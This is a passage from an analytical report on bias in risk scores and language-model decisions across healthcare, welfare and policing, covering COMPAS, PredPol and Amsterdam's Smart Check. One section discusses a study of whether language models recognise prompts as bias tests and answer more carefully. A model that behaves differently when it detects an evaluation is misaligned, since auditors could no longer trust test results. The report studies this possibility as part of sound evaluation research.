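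Jeong and colleagues trained models to find people with undiagnosed illness, using either recorded diagnoses or blood test results as the label. The models trained on diagnoses found 23 to 29 per cent fewer people with abnormal blood results than the models trained on blood results. For anaemia, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying who had low haemoglobin at enrolment, so a hospital that tested its models against later diagnoses would have chosen the wrong one. These findings weaken the case for diagnoses as the obvious replacement for cost.

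A single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, however. When the project tested some participants again a few years later, only 26 per cent of those whose anaemia was still unrecorded had haemoglobin in the anaemic range. Doctors may also have had good reason not to record a borderline value. The 62 per cent figure therefore overstates how much lasting illness doctors missed.

Volunteers for research projects such as UK Biobank tend to be healthier than the general population, which complicates comparisons between risk scores and actual health. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) reports that QRISK3, a British score for the risk of heart disease, overestimated risk by as much as 20 per cent in UK Biobank, particularly among older participants. The score may overestimate risk for older people in general, or only for older people who volunteer.

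Even a perfect measure of illness would not settle who should get one of the limited places in a care-management programme. These programmes are based on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most, but some may be too ill for a nurse's calls to help, while the calls might keep others with fewer illnesses out of hospital. To test that assumption, researchers would need to offer places to some eligible patients at random and compare their outcomes with those of the rest, rather than compare patients with the same score.

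## Experiments with language models that judge patients and defendants

The scores described so far use structured records or fixed measurements. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from text. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of web pages, books and articles. At this stage they don't choose a label such as "fraud found" or "cost of care", so they can't correct historical bias by choosing a better one.

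A language model can still learn past inequality from the text it is trained on. Pain is a good example because doctors have no objective test for it. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite evidence that minority patients in the United States get less pain treatment than white patients. They also cite an experiment in which half of the white medical students and junior doctors sampled held false beliefs about biological differences between races, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. A model trained on text that reflects such beliefs could learn to rate Black patients' pain lower too.

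Developers can add bias in later steps. They filter the text for quality and offensive content. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research showing that these filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. Developers then use a reward model, a second program that scores answers, to steer the language model towards answers people prefer. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), this kind of training made answers more helpful but also more dependent on irrelevant demographic details, partly because the reward model reacted to those details.

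### Changing one detail of a case

Lighthouse Reports tested Rotterdam's welfare score by changing one input and leaving the rest alone. Researchers can do the same with a language model if they can send it prompts. They write a case, make two copies that differ only in the person's race, income, housing or dialect, and compare the model's answers. In a medical case, both copies describe the same symptoms, so a difference in health can't explain a gap between the answers, whereas it could when auditors compare real groups of patients.

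A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose researchers change the patient from male to female in 1,000 prompts, and the model's decision changes in 100 of them. If the decision also changes in 90 of 1,000 cases when they send an identical prompt twice, most of the 100 changes are probably noise. Changes in opposite directions also offset each other. If 55 of the 100 make the woman's case less urgent and 45 make it more urgent, the net gap is only one percentage point.

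### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

The largest of these medical experiments appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a summary from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six for each combination of model, case and background.

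The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The gap in mental-health assessments was especially large. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* puts the rate for LGBTQIA+ patients at six to seven times the rate for other groups. The models also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. All nine models showed these patterns, which held up after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

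The income result most clearly resembles an old inequality, in which richer patients get more care. The result for Black patients is the opposite of the undertreatment of pain, though unnecessary invasive procedures also harm patients. The models may have learned stereotypes about who is mentally ill or in crisis, but the experiment can't trace a recommendation to particular texts. It shows only that the description of the patient caused the difference in recommendations.

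UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that a warning in the prompt reduced bias in 67 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, one of the nine models.

### Null results for race and sex

Several of the same researchers later tested OpenAI's consumer health service, which was already in public use. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) sent it 60 cases, each in 16 versions. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0 per cent of Black patients and 14.3 per cent of white patients. The difference was not statistically significant and so does not establish racial bias, but the test could not rule out a serious amount of it, because the true gap could lie between about 8 points in Black patients' favour and 14 points against them.

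Young and Matthews ran a more precise test in November 2026. They gave 17 models six cases they had written themselves, and gave most of the models another 50 written by a clinician. Each patient was a man or woman of one of four races, which the prompt either stated or implied through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The table shows results from the 50 cases when the prompt stated race and sex.

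| Model | High opioid dose for the white man | Largest difference from his pain rating (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93% | −0.02 (Black woman) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | −0.09 (white woman) |
| Beam | 48% | +0.17 (Black woman) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | −0.07 (Asian woman) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26% | +0.05 (Hispanic woman) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 11% | +0.15 (Black man) |
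| Gemma 3 12B | 6% | +0.05 (Hispanic woman) |

Under a looser correction, applied within each model, six differences remained, all favouring Black patients. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. But changing the patient's race or sex altered the share of high doses by at most about 10 points, while changing the model altered it by up to 87. Even the same Gemma model recommended the high dose about 25 points more often when the researchers ran it through a different service at a different numerical precision, so a hospital can't rely on someone else's test of the same model.

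The null result is strongest for pain ratings. The reference answer in all 50 cases was to offer an opioid, so the cases can't show whether a model treats patients differently when a doctor should refuse one. The models also had to answer in a short fixed format, and *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* found that forced-choice tests miss failures that appear only in open-ended answers. Still, Young and Matthews spent only $14.68 on the paid models, so a hospital could afford to repeat the test on its own system.

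### When a model identifies the test

A null result could also mean that the model gave careful answers because it had identified the prompt as a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined this possibility with five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5. They used job applications, loan files and emergency cases that signalled race and sex only through names.

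In one part of the experiment, the models ranked four files that were identical except for the names, and they ranked all four equally every time. When asked in an open question what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. But the files gave no grounds for a different ranking, and the models also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a racial preference.

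Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among files of varying quality. Only 2 per cent of the models' responses then identified it, unprompted, as a bias test, and the researchers still found no significant racial difference. Across all the formats, none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. This is good evidence that identifying the test doesn't explain the null result for hiring, where the researchers collected extra data. In emergency cases, the ranking test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported.

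The emergency cases, which came from *AgentFairBench* (2026), were also weaker. Experts agreed with the benchmark's intended answers for only 67 per cent of them, compared with 92 per cent of loan files. The models had to decide whether to escalate a patient's case, whereas real triage sets an order of priority.

### Where newer tests still find differences

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), also by Young and Matthews, is less reassuring. Changing a patient's gender and first name altered the urgency level in 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Young and Matthews cite separate research in which repeating an unchanged prompt altered clinical decisions in 2.5 to 23.7 per cent of pairs. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that random variation could explain the lowest figures in *EQUITRIAGE*, though probably not the highest.

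Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on children's emergency cases. They added one phrase at a time, such as "Uninsured", and told the models to ignore non-clinical details. Qwen2.5-7B's urgency level changed in 16 per cent of these variants. The figure fell to 5 per cent after further training on triage cases labelled with nurses' decisions. Larger models and medical models were not consistently more stable.

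These rates don't measure a gap between groups, because Aljohani and colleagues compared each variant with a case that had no added phrase. A changed answer after adding "White" or "commercially insured" could therefore count too. The improved model may also have learned bias from the nurses. If nurses had underrated symptoms that are more common in one group, the model could copy their mistake and still give the same answer whatever race the prompt stated.

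Young and Matthews summarise a 2026 study in which Jarrett and colleagues checked changes in priority against what later happened to patients. Mentioning homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history led to harmful changes, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not. Together with the income gap in the 2025 study, this suggests that a test limited to race and sex could miss bias linked to poverty and stigma. The direction of bias can also differ between groups. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one of them, Qwen, recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients but rated women's need for pain medication lower.

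### Dialect and hypothetical trials

People rarely state their race when they write, but their dialect may suggest it. Sociolinguists have studied reactions to dialect with the matched-guise test, in which participants hear the same passage in two accents and answer questions about the speakers. *Aligning to What?* (2025) traces the test to work published in 1960.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues adapted this test to language models. They used tweets in African American English and Standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning. They measured how likely the models were to complete a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] is" with various adjectives. The models associated African American English with more negative traits. But when the prompt explicitly named Black people,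 the stereotypes were comparatively positive. Haq and Saldías note that this contrast was especially strong in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Hofmann and colleagues also presented tweets as statements by defendants in hypothetical criminal trials. The models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. Unlike COMPAS, these models were not built to assess defendants, and a verdict should not be based on the wording of a tweet. The experiment shows that dialect can influence a model's judgement of a person, but it does not measure how often a court would reach a worse decision.

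Some later models still show the underlying prejudice. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. The models rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The gap grew when the models rated both versions together. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, in contrast to the 2024 result. The study measured only character traits, so it doesn't show whether these models would also convict speakers of the dialect more often.

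### Benefit questions and case notes

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) included questions about eligibility for US government benefits. They placed each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots before a question that contained all the relevant facts about eligibility, so the right answer did not depend on who had written the conversation. Yet answers from Llama 3 and Qwen3 varied with the writer's ethnicity and sex, and Qwen3 was more sensitive than Llama 3 on these questions.

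This design is more realistic than stating a person's race, but it makes the cause of a difference harder to isolate. The conversations differed in subject as well as style, so if one group had asked more about money or illness, that could have affected the answers. A significant difference on one question also doesn't mean that a group was consistently more likely to be told that it qualified.

*FairFund-Bench* (2026) tests a related decision, the allocation of charitable aid. It pairs the same appeals for help with names that signal different races and genders, so every group appears equally often with every cause of need. Vohra and Ravikiran report that models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. This result may not apply to benefits offices, which must follow eligibility rules, whereas a charity can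 choose whom it finds deserving.

Case notes can also introduce bias, because the official who writes them chooses the words. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which a single sentence of stigmatising language in a clinical note shifted models towards less aggressive treatment. The same problem could affect the language model that classified family case notes in Toronto. If caseworkers described some families as "uncooperative" and others as "overwhelmed" for the same missed appointment, removing race from the notes would not remove that difference.

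### Choosing the cue and judging the difference

Researchers also have to decide how to signal a person's identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group can lead to different results. Even two names for the same group can do this. In one of Young and Matthews's tests, Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a white man's, but most of the gap came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. If Young and Matthews had used only that name for white men, they might have reported a bias against them.

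A careless case description can also hide bias. In a pilot test, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the description, and the models repeated it in 61 to 100 per cent of answers. The researchers removed the rating from the main experiments because models that copied it were not assessing the patient.

Some differences between answers are medically reasonable. A homeless patient may need a longer hospital stay because they have nowhere to keep a wound clean, and a patient who needs an interpreter may have given an incomplete history. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), expert graders decided that 91 per cent of paired answers should not differ. They found bias in 26 per cent of answers, but the rate varied significantly between graders. Written cases also omit the patient's manner and the conversation with the nurse, which both affect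 real triage.

A perfect result on a paired test would show only a narrow kind of fairness. The care-management score that predicted cost underestimated Black patients' needs, but it never used race, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. The invented benefits office would pass for the same reason. A paired test can detect departures from formal neutrality, but to find material discrimination, researchers also need to know how real patients and claimants fare.

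## Police and court risk scores compared with recorded outcomes

Courts and police forces record what happens to people after scoring them, so researchers can compare the scores with these outcomes. Hospitals can check their scores against blood tests, but courts have to rely mainly on new arrests, which depend on what the police did as well as on what the person did.

### COMPAS in Broward County

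COMPAS is commercial software from Northpointe, now called Equivant, that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Defendants answer more than 130 questions, usually within a day of going to jail, and the software combines their answers with official records to produce scores from 1 to 10. None of the questions is about race. In Broward County, Florida, judges consulted the scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

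*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, described two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. A Black 18-year-old who had taken a child's bicycle received a risk score of 8, but she had no new charges in the next two years. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3 and later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse. To check whether these cases were part of a pattern, the journalists requested the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014.

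For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, about 4 per cent of the matches were wrong. A person counted as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. The journalists treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction of reoffending. The table is calculated from their counts for 7,214 people.

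| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of medium or high scores that were correct | 63% | 59% |

Among people whom police did not arrest again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those whom police did arrest again, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. Even when ProPublica counted only "high" scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

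Northpointe disputed the analysis and defended COMPAS with the measure in the last row. A judge could rely on a medium or high score about equally for both groups, and it was wrong slightly more often for white defendants. Chouldechova's identity shows that, because the groups' rearrest rates differed, their false positive rates would have differed even if the score had performed equally on the other measures. If 61 per cent of medium or high scores had been correct in both groups and the score had missed 37 per cent of reoffenders in both, the false positive rates would still have been about 43 per cent for black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants.

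ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for earlier crimes, later arrests, age and sex. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the adjustment covers only a few of the factors in the COMPAS questionnaire. The remaining gap could come from answers about work or family that predict rearrest, from answers that mainly stand in for race, or from both.

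### Reanalyses of the Florida data

Hundreds of tests of fairness methods have probably used the data ProPublica published. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) pointed out a mistake in the two-year file that had gone unreported for three years. The file should have included only people scored before April 2014, because the arrest records ended in April 2016. ProPublica had applied this cutoff to people with no new arrest but had kept everyone who had been arrested again, including 998 people scored after the cutoff.

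Removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. It also lowers the share of medium and high scores that were correct, from 61 per cent to roughly 52 if the score missed the same share of reoffenders as before. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds, but its rearrest figures were too high.

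Other risk scores besides COMPAS have also shown racial differences. ProPublica describes a 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme, in which another score wrongly classed 42.7 per cent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 per cent of white men. In a 2016 study of about 34,000 federal offenders, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that Black offenders had higher average scores on the federal courts' own tool, but concluded that bias was not the reason.

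The main figures on COMPAS are no longer in serious dispute. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants had received higher scores far more often than white defendants, and a given score was about equally reliable for both groups. COMPAS predicted reoffending only moderately well. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked them correctly about 64 per cent of the time, with almost no difference by race. People still disagree about which of these facts matters for fairness, and most of them assume that a new arrest is a good measure of a new crime.

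### How the result depends on undetected crime

If police in Broward County had caught every Black reoffender but missed 23 per cent of white reoffenders, regardless of their scores, the true reoffending rate would have been 51 per cent in both groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 77 per cent of white defendants and 63 per cent of Black defendants would have reoffended, so Northpointe's defence would fail. The false positive rates would have been 16 per cent for white defendants and 45 per cent for Black defendants, a wider gap than ProPublica reported. Nobody knows whether detection differed by that much, and the arrest records can't be used to find out.

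Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, used surveys to try to measure the problem. They sampled 10,000 people from the court records of Harris County, Texas, and calculated four risk scores for each person. Two are from the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial. The third is Virginia's pretrial score, and the fourth is OGRS3, a British score for reconviction. They could not include COMPAS because its formula is secret.

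The researchers first compared Black and white people of the same sex and age group with similar arrest records, and found that their risk scores differed very little. They then used two national surveys to estimate how many offences had not led to an arrest. In one, people report whether they have taken or sold drugs or driven while drunk, and in the other, victims report thefts and violence. The researchers used these surveys to estimate the share of each group's offences that lead to arrest. They then divided each group's arrests by that share to estimate its total offences, as with the faulty claims in North and South.

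Zilka and colleagues divided the undetected offences among the people in their sample, giving more to those with more arrests for that kind of crime. They then matched people again, this time on estimated offences. The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were than white people's, as a percentage of each score's range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences | If Black arrest rates were five times the estimate |
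|---|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| Virginia pretrial score | 2.8 | 10.7 | 18.2 |

An auditor who relied on arrests would conclude from the first column that the scores were close to neutral. The second column suggests that Black people got higher scores than white people who had offended about as much, because more of their offences were on record. The differences are not huge. On the six-point scale for any new arrest, 7.1 per cent is about a third of a point, but that can move someone across a threshold.

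These figures depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check. The main estimate assigned all of a group's offences to people with an arrest record, which is clearly too many. When the researchers instead estimated the share committed by people with a record, the gaps were slightly smaller. They also had no data on how closely undetected crimes follow past arrests, so they tried several values, and the gap between Black and white people remained with every value. But people may not report their crimes in a survey, and national arrest rates may not fit one Texas county. For Hispanic people, the second comparison did not show a consistently larger gap than the first, and the results changed a lot with the assumptions, partly because the victim survey included too few Hispanic offenders.

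How well arrests reflect offending also depends on the kind of crime. In the surveys, Black men were more likely than white men to be arrested for a drug offence or drunk driving they had committed. Violent crime is different because victims usually see the offender and often call the police. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider arrests for violent crime a less distorted measure of offending, so defenders of risk scores can argue that courts should predict only those arrests.

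That would give courts a better label, but some problems would remain. The gap for the violent-arrest score in the table also grew, though by less than the gap for any new arrest, possibly because a score for future violence can still count past charges of other kinds, so drug policing could affect it. In Broward County, COMPAS's violence score also wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as white defendants. Because violent arrests are rarer, most predictions of them were wrong. Only 20 per cent of the people COMPAS expected to commit a violent crime were arrested for one within two years.

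### PredPol's predictions and the census

Researchers had used simulations to test PredPol's formula for ranking places. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo, instead analysed more than 5.9 million predictions that the company had sent to police departments. Reporters had found the predictions on an unsecured server, and they estimated that the software could have influenced patrols around more than one in 33 US residents between 2018 and 2021.

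The journalists compared the predictions with census data on each neighbourhood in 38 jurisdictions. Neighbourhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and better off, and many went years without a prediction. The software disproportionately directed officers to neighbourhoods with higher proportions of Black, Latino and low-income residents than the city or county as a whole.

This is strong evidence of where the software sent police, which outsiders had not had before, but much weaker evidence that the predictions were wrong. Singal, in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, criticised the investigation for treating the pattern as proof of bias. Suppose the census shows that a neighbourhood has 10 per cent of a city's residents, and it receives 30 per cent of the city's predictions. Whether that is too many depends on its share of burglaries, which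 the census does not record. If 30 per cent of the city's burglaries happen there, the predictions match the crime. If the true figure is 15 per cent, the neighbourhood gets twice as many predictions as it should, and if it is 45 per cent, its residents get too little protection.

Police records can't reliably supply the missing figure, and a victim survey could only with the local detail that Bogotá's survey lacked. The Markup linked its findings to the Oakland simulation, but that simulation was about drug crime, and its results may not apply to burglary.

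Even accurate predictions can burden residents unequally, because people in heavily patrolled areas may be stopped more often, including people who have never broken the law. A city should be able to justify this by showing that the patrols prevent crime. To attribute the burden to the software, researchers would also need to know where officers would have gone without it. The Markup compared the predictions with arrests in 11 departments that shared data and found no strong link, so it is unclear how much the software changed policing there.

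The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from 2018 with reported crimes. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than half of one per cent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type at the predicted place and time. Patrols that deterred crime could make correct predictions look wrong, but a Plainfield police captain said that the department had hardly used the software.

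The result suggests the predictions were of little practical use to an officer, though it doesn't show they were worse than the alternatives. Crime is very rare in any one small box during one shift. If a randomly chosen box had a one in 1,000 chance of a matching crime, PredPol would have been about four times better than chance and still wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. A comparison with an ordinary hot-spot map would have been more informative. The Plainfield figure also gives no information about race, because software can be equally inaccurate in every neighbourhood.

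### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013 Chicago's police began using the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their estimated risk of being a victim or offender in a shooting. In *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, researchers linked to the RAND Corporation, compared the 426 people on an early version of the list with similar people who were not on it.

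Being on the list made no measurable difference to a person's chance of being the victim of a shooting or homicide, but people on it were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers had used the list to look for suspects after shootings, although its stated purpose was prevention. If so, the extra arrests don't show that the prediction was accurate, and a developer who retrained the model on them would have mistaken an effect of the list for evidence that it worked.

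The list also missed all but three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over about a year. Three is far more than one would expect if the 426 people on the list had been chosen at random from a city of 2.7 million, so the model did identify people at unusual risk. But the police could not have prevented many killings by concentrating on them.

Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people. In January 2020, the city's inspector general reported that the police had stopped using the scores in November 2019. The inspector general criticised the scores as unreliable and warned that people could face consequences because of arrests that never led to a conviction.

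### Crime prediction in British forces

In February 2025, Amnesty International UK published *Automated Racism*, a report on predictive policing in Britain. It found that at least 33 police forces had used predictive tools, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing*. Of these, 32 had predicted where crime would happen and 11 had assessed individuals, so at least ten had done both. The figures are good evidence of how widely the tools have spread, but not of how much officers relied on them or whether a force still uses every tool it has tried.

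Amnesty also claimed that the tools are "supercharging racism" by using biased records to target poor and racialised communities further. The Justice Gap quotes a resident of one such area, who said that officers arrive in a "hotspot" already believing that the people there are dangerous. This is evidence that the label can affect how police behave, but officers called places hot spots long before they had predictive software. To show that the software made policing more unequal, Amnesty would have needed to compare the resulting patrols with those the same forces would have planned without it.

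The National Police Chiefs' Council, which has called policing institutionally racist, replied that forces use a wide range of data to decide how to respond to crime, and that the public would expect them to focus on the places with the most reported crime. This is a reasonable defence of hot-spot policing in general, but it doesn't address Amnesty's concern about the records, because reported crime is the measure in dispute.

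Better evidence on outcomes exists for Avon and Somerset Police, which developed at least 23 models to predict, for example, who would commit burglary, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. For *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess obtained more than 36,000 performance figures for 13 of these models. Liberty, the campaign group whose newsroom took part in the investigation, is supporting a legal challenge to the programme, but the performance figures come from the police.

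In a review for the journalists, the auditing firm Eticas found that most of the models had low precision, meaning that many of the people they flagged did not have the predicted outcome. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten people flagged by a burglary model went on to offend. The force said it had never used that model and that an automatic process had kept producing figures from an old file.

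The force does use the Offender Management App, which was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. According to the latest figures, from July 2025, three in four people flagged by its model go on to offend, but the model flags only one in three of those who offend. For every 100 people it flags, about 75 offend, and another 150 offenders go unflagged. Its flags are correct more often than COMPAS's were in Florida, but the two systems cover different people, so the comparison may mean little. The figures count only offences that the police recorded, so they carry the same uncertainty as rearrest figures.

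Nobody has published these error rates by ethnicity. When the journalists asked about bias, the force sent a screenshot of a program that compared the average scores of white people and people of colour and found "no significant difference". Eticas replied that this was not a test for discriminatory outcomes. Two groups can have the same average score even if the model is wrong much more often about one of them. The force says on its website that an ethics group reviews each data science project, but a spokesperson said the group had never met because no model had raised potential ethical issues.

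Two other models, meant to identify children at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation, originally used Bristol City Council records on matters such as school absence, rent arrears and free school meals. Researchers had warned that some of these could be proxies for poverty. The police then wanted to cover five council areas but could not agree on data sharing with the other councils, so they rebuilt the models with police data alone. After the change, council staff found that children they knew to be vulnerable no longer appeared in the results. One staff member complained that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. By June 2023 the council had stopped using both models.

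Removing the welfare data reduced one source of bias against poor families but made the models worse at finding children in need. When reviewers from Social Finance tried to test the models in 2023, they could not find the source code or a list of the variables. The head of the council team that had used the models said staff had never relied on the scores. Without records, neither he nor his critics can show how the models affected particular children.

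### British policy in 2025 and 2026

Campaigners have asked Parliament to ban these tools. In 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have banned police forces from predicting crime by profiling people or using their location or past behaviour. It would have gone further than EU law, which bans only some predictions about individuals. Berry argued that such tools would violate privacy and the presumption of innocence even if they were accurate. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk-profiling systems more generally, as Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reported.

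In January 2026 the government announced £115 million over three years to identify, test and extend new police AI tools, along with a national centre, Police.AI, to build and check models, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. *Police chiefs could trial 'Minority Report policing'* (McCaffrey, 2026) reported that Andy Marsh, who heads the College of Policing, named predictive analytics as one of three main uses for the technology. Marsh was chief constable of Avon and Somerset when the force built many of its models. He has said the college will test the tools rigorously and spread the ones that work.

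The new centre could produce the missing comparisons, such as error rates by ethnicity and results from areas without the software. But it will build models as well as check them, so it may have to evaluate its own models. In *Police use of AI*, written for Liberty, Cardoso (2026) welcomes the centre's expertise and argues that it needs the power to regulate forces. Cardoso also wants the government to withhold money for new tools until a force has shown that they are effective, safe and compatible with people's rights.

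On 25 November 2026 the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. It will examine whether the tools deliver their intended benefits and how forces should adopt new ones, according to UK Parliament's *New inquiry* (2026). Avon and Somerset Police say they are looking for an independent party to review their models.

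## Field trials and live pilots: algorithms compared with human decisions

An agency deciding whether to keep a risk score needs to know whether decisions become more or less unequal when the score replaces or advises caseworkers, judges or police analysts. It can't learn this from the score's error rates alone, because the people who would decide without the score may be just as biased, and the agency may never have counted their mistakes. The best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign which cases get a score. A live pilot without random assignment provides weaker evidence, but it can reveal faults that earlier tests missed.

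### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit them at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's initial review. Officials wanted it to flag fewer people and to be correct about a larger share of them, and they projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

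Amsterdam released its code and documents as soon as journalists asked, whereas Rotterdam had withheld its training labels. Amsterdam also ran the journalists' tests on its own data and sent them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is based on those totals.

The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input contributed to a score.

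The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted involved subjective judgement, whereas staff flagged only about 7 per cent of people in their ordinary work. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If exactly half of the training cases and 7 per cent of real applications deserved investigation, and the two sets of files were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to only about a 9 per cent chance that an application deserved investigation.

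### Opposite verdicts from the same table

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse published these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
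| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants when measured by false positive rates. Among applicants whose applications were in order, it flagged non-Dutch applicants at 1.7 times the rate of Dutch applicants. However, a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so the model was biased against them when measured by false discovery rates.

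The table implies that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. With base rates that far apart, Chouldechova's identity makes a conflict of this kind hard to avoid. Both rates are far above 7 per cent, so the table doesn't describe an ordinary month of applications.

The second result depends heavily on the labels. If staff had judged non-Dutch files more harshly, and one in ten of the "correct" flags in that group was really a mistake, the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would rise to 40 per cent, slightly above the rate for Dutch applicants. Both measures would then be worse for non-Dutch applicants.

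The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged (the second row). Officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that every group should bear equally. They rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with efficiency. But equalising the share of the whole group doesn't give people with correct applications the same chance of being flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of each group, a non-Dutch applicant with a correct application would still have had a 34 per cent chance of a flag, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch one, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applications were correct.

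### Changing the weights

The first model failed by the city's own measure because it wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct this.

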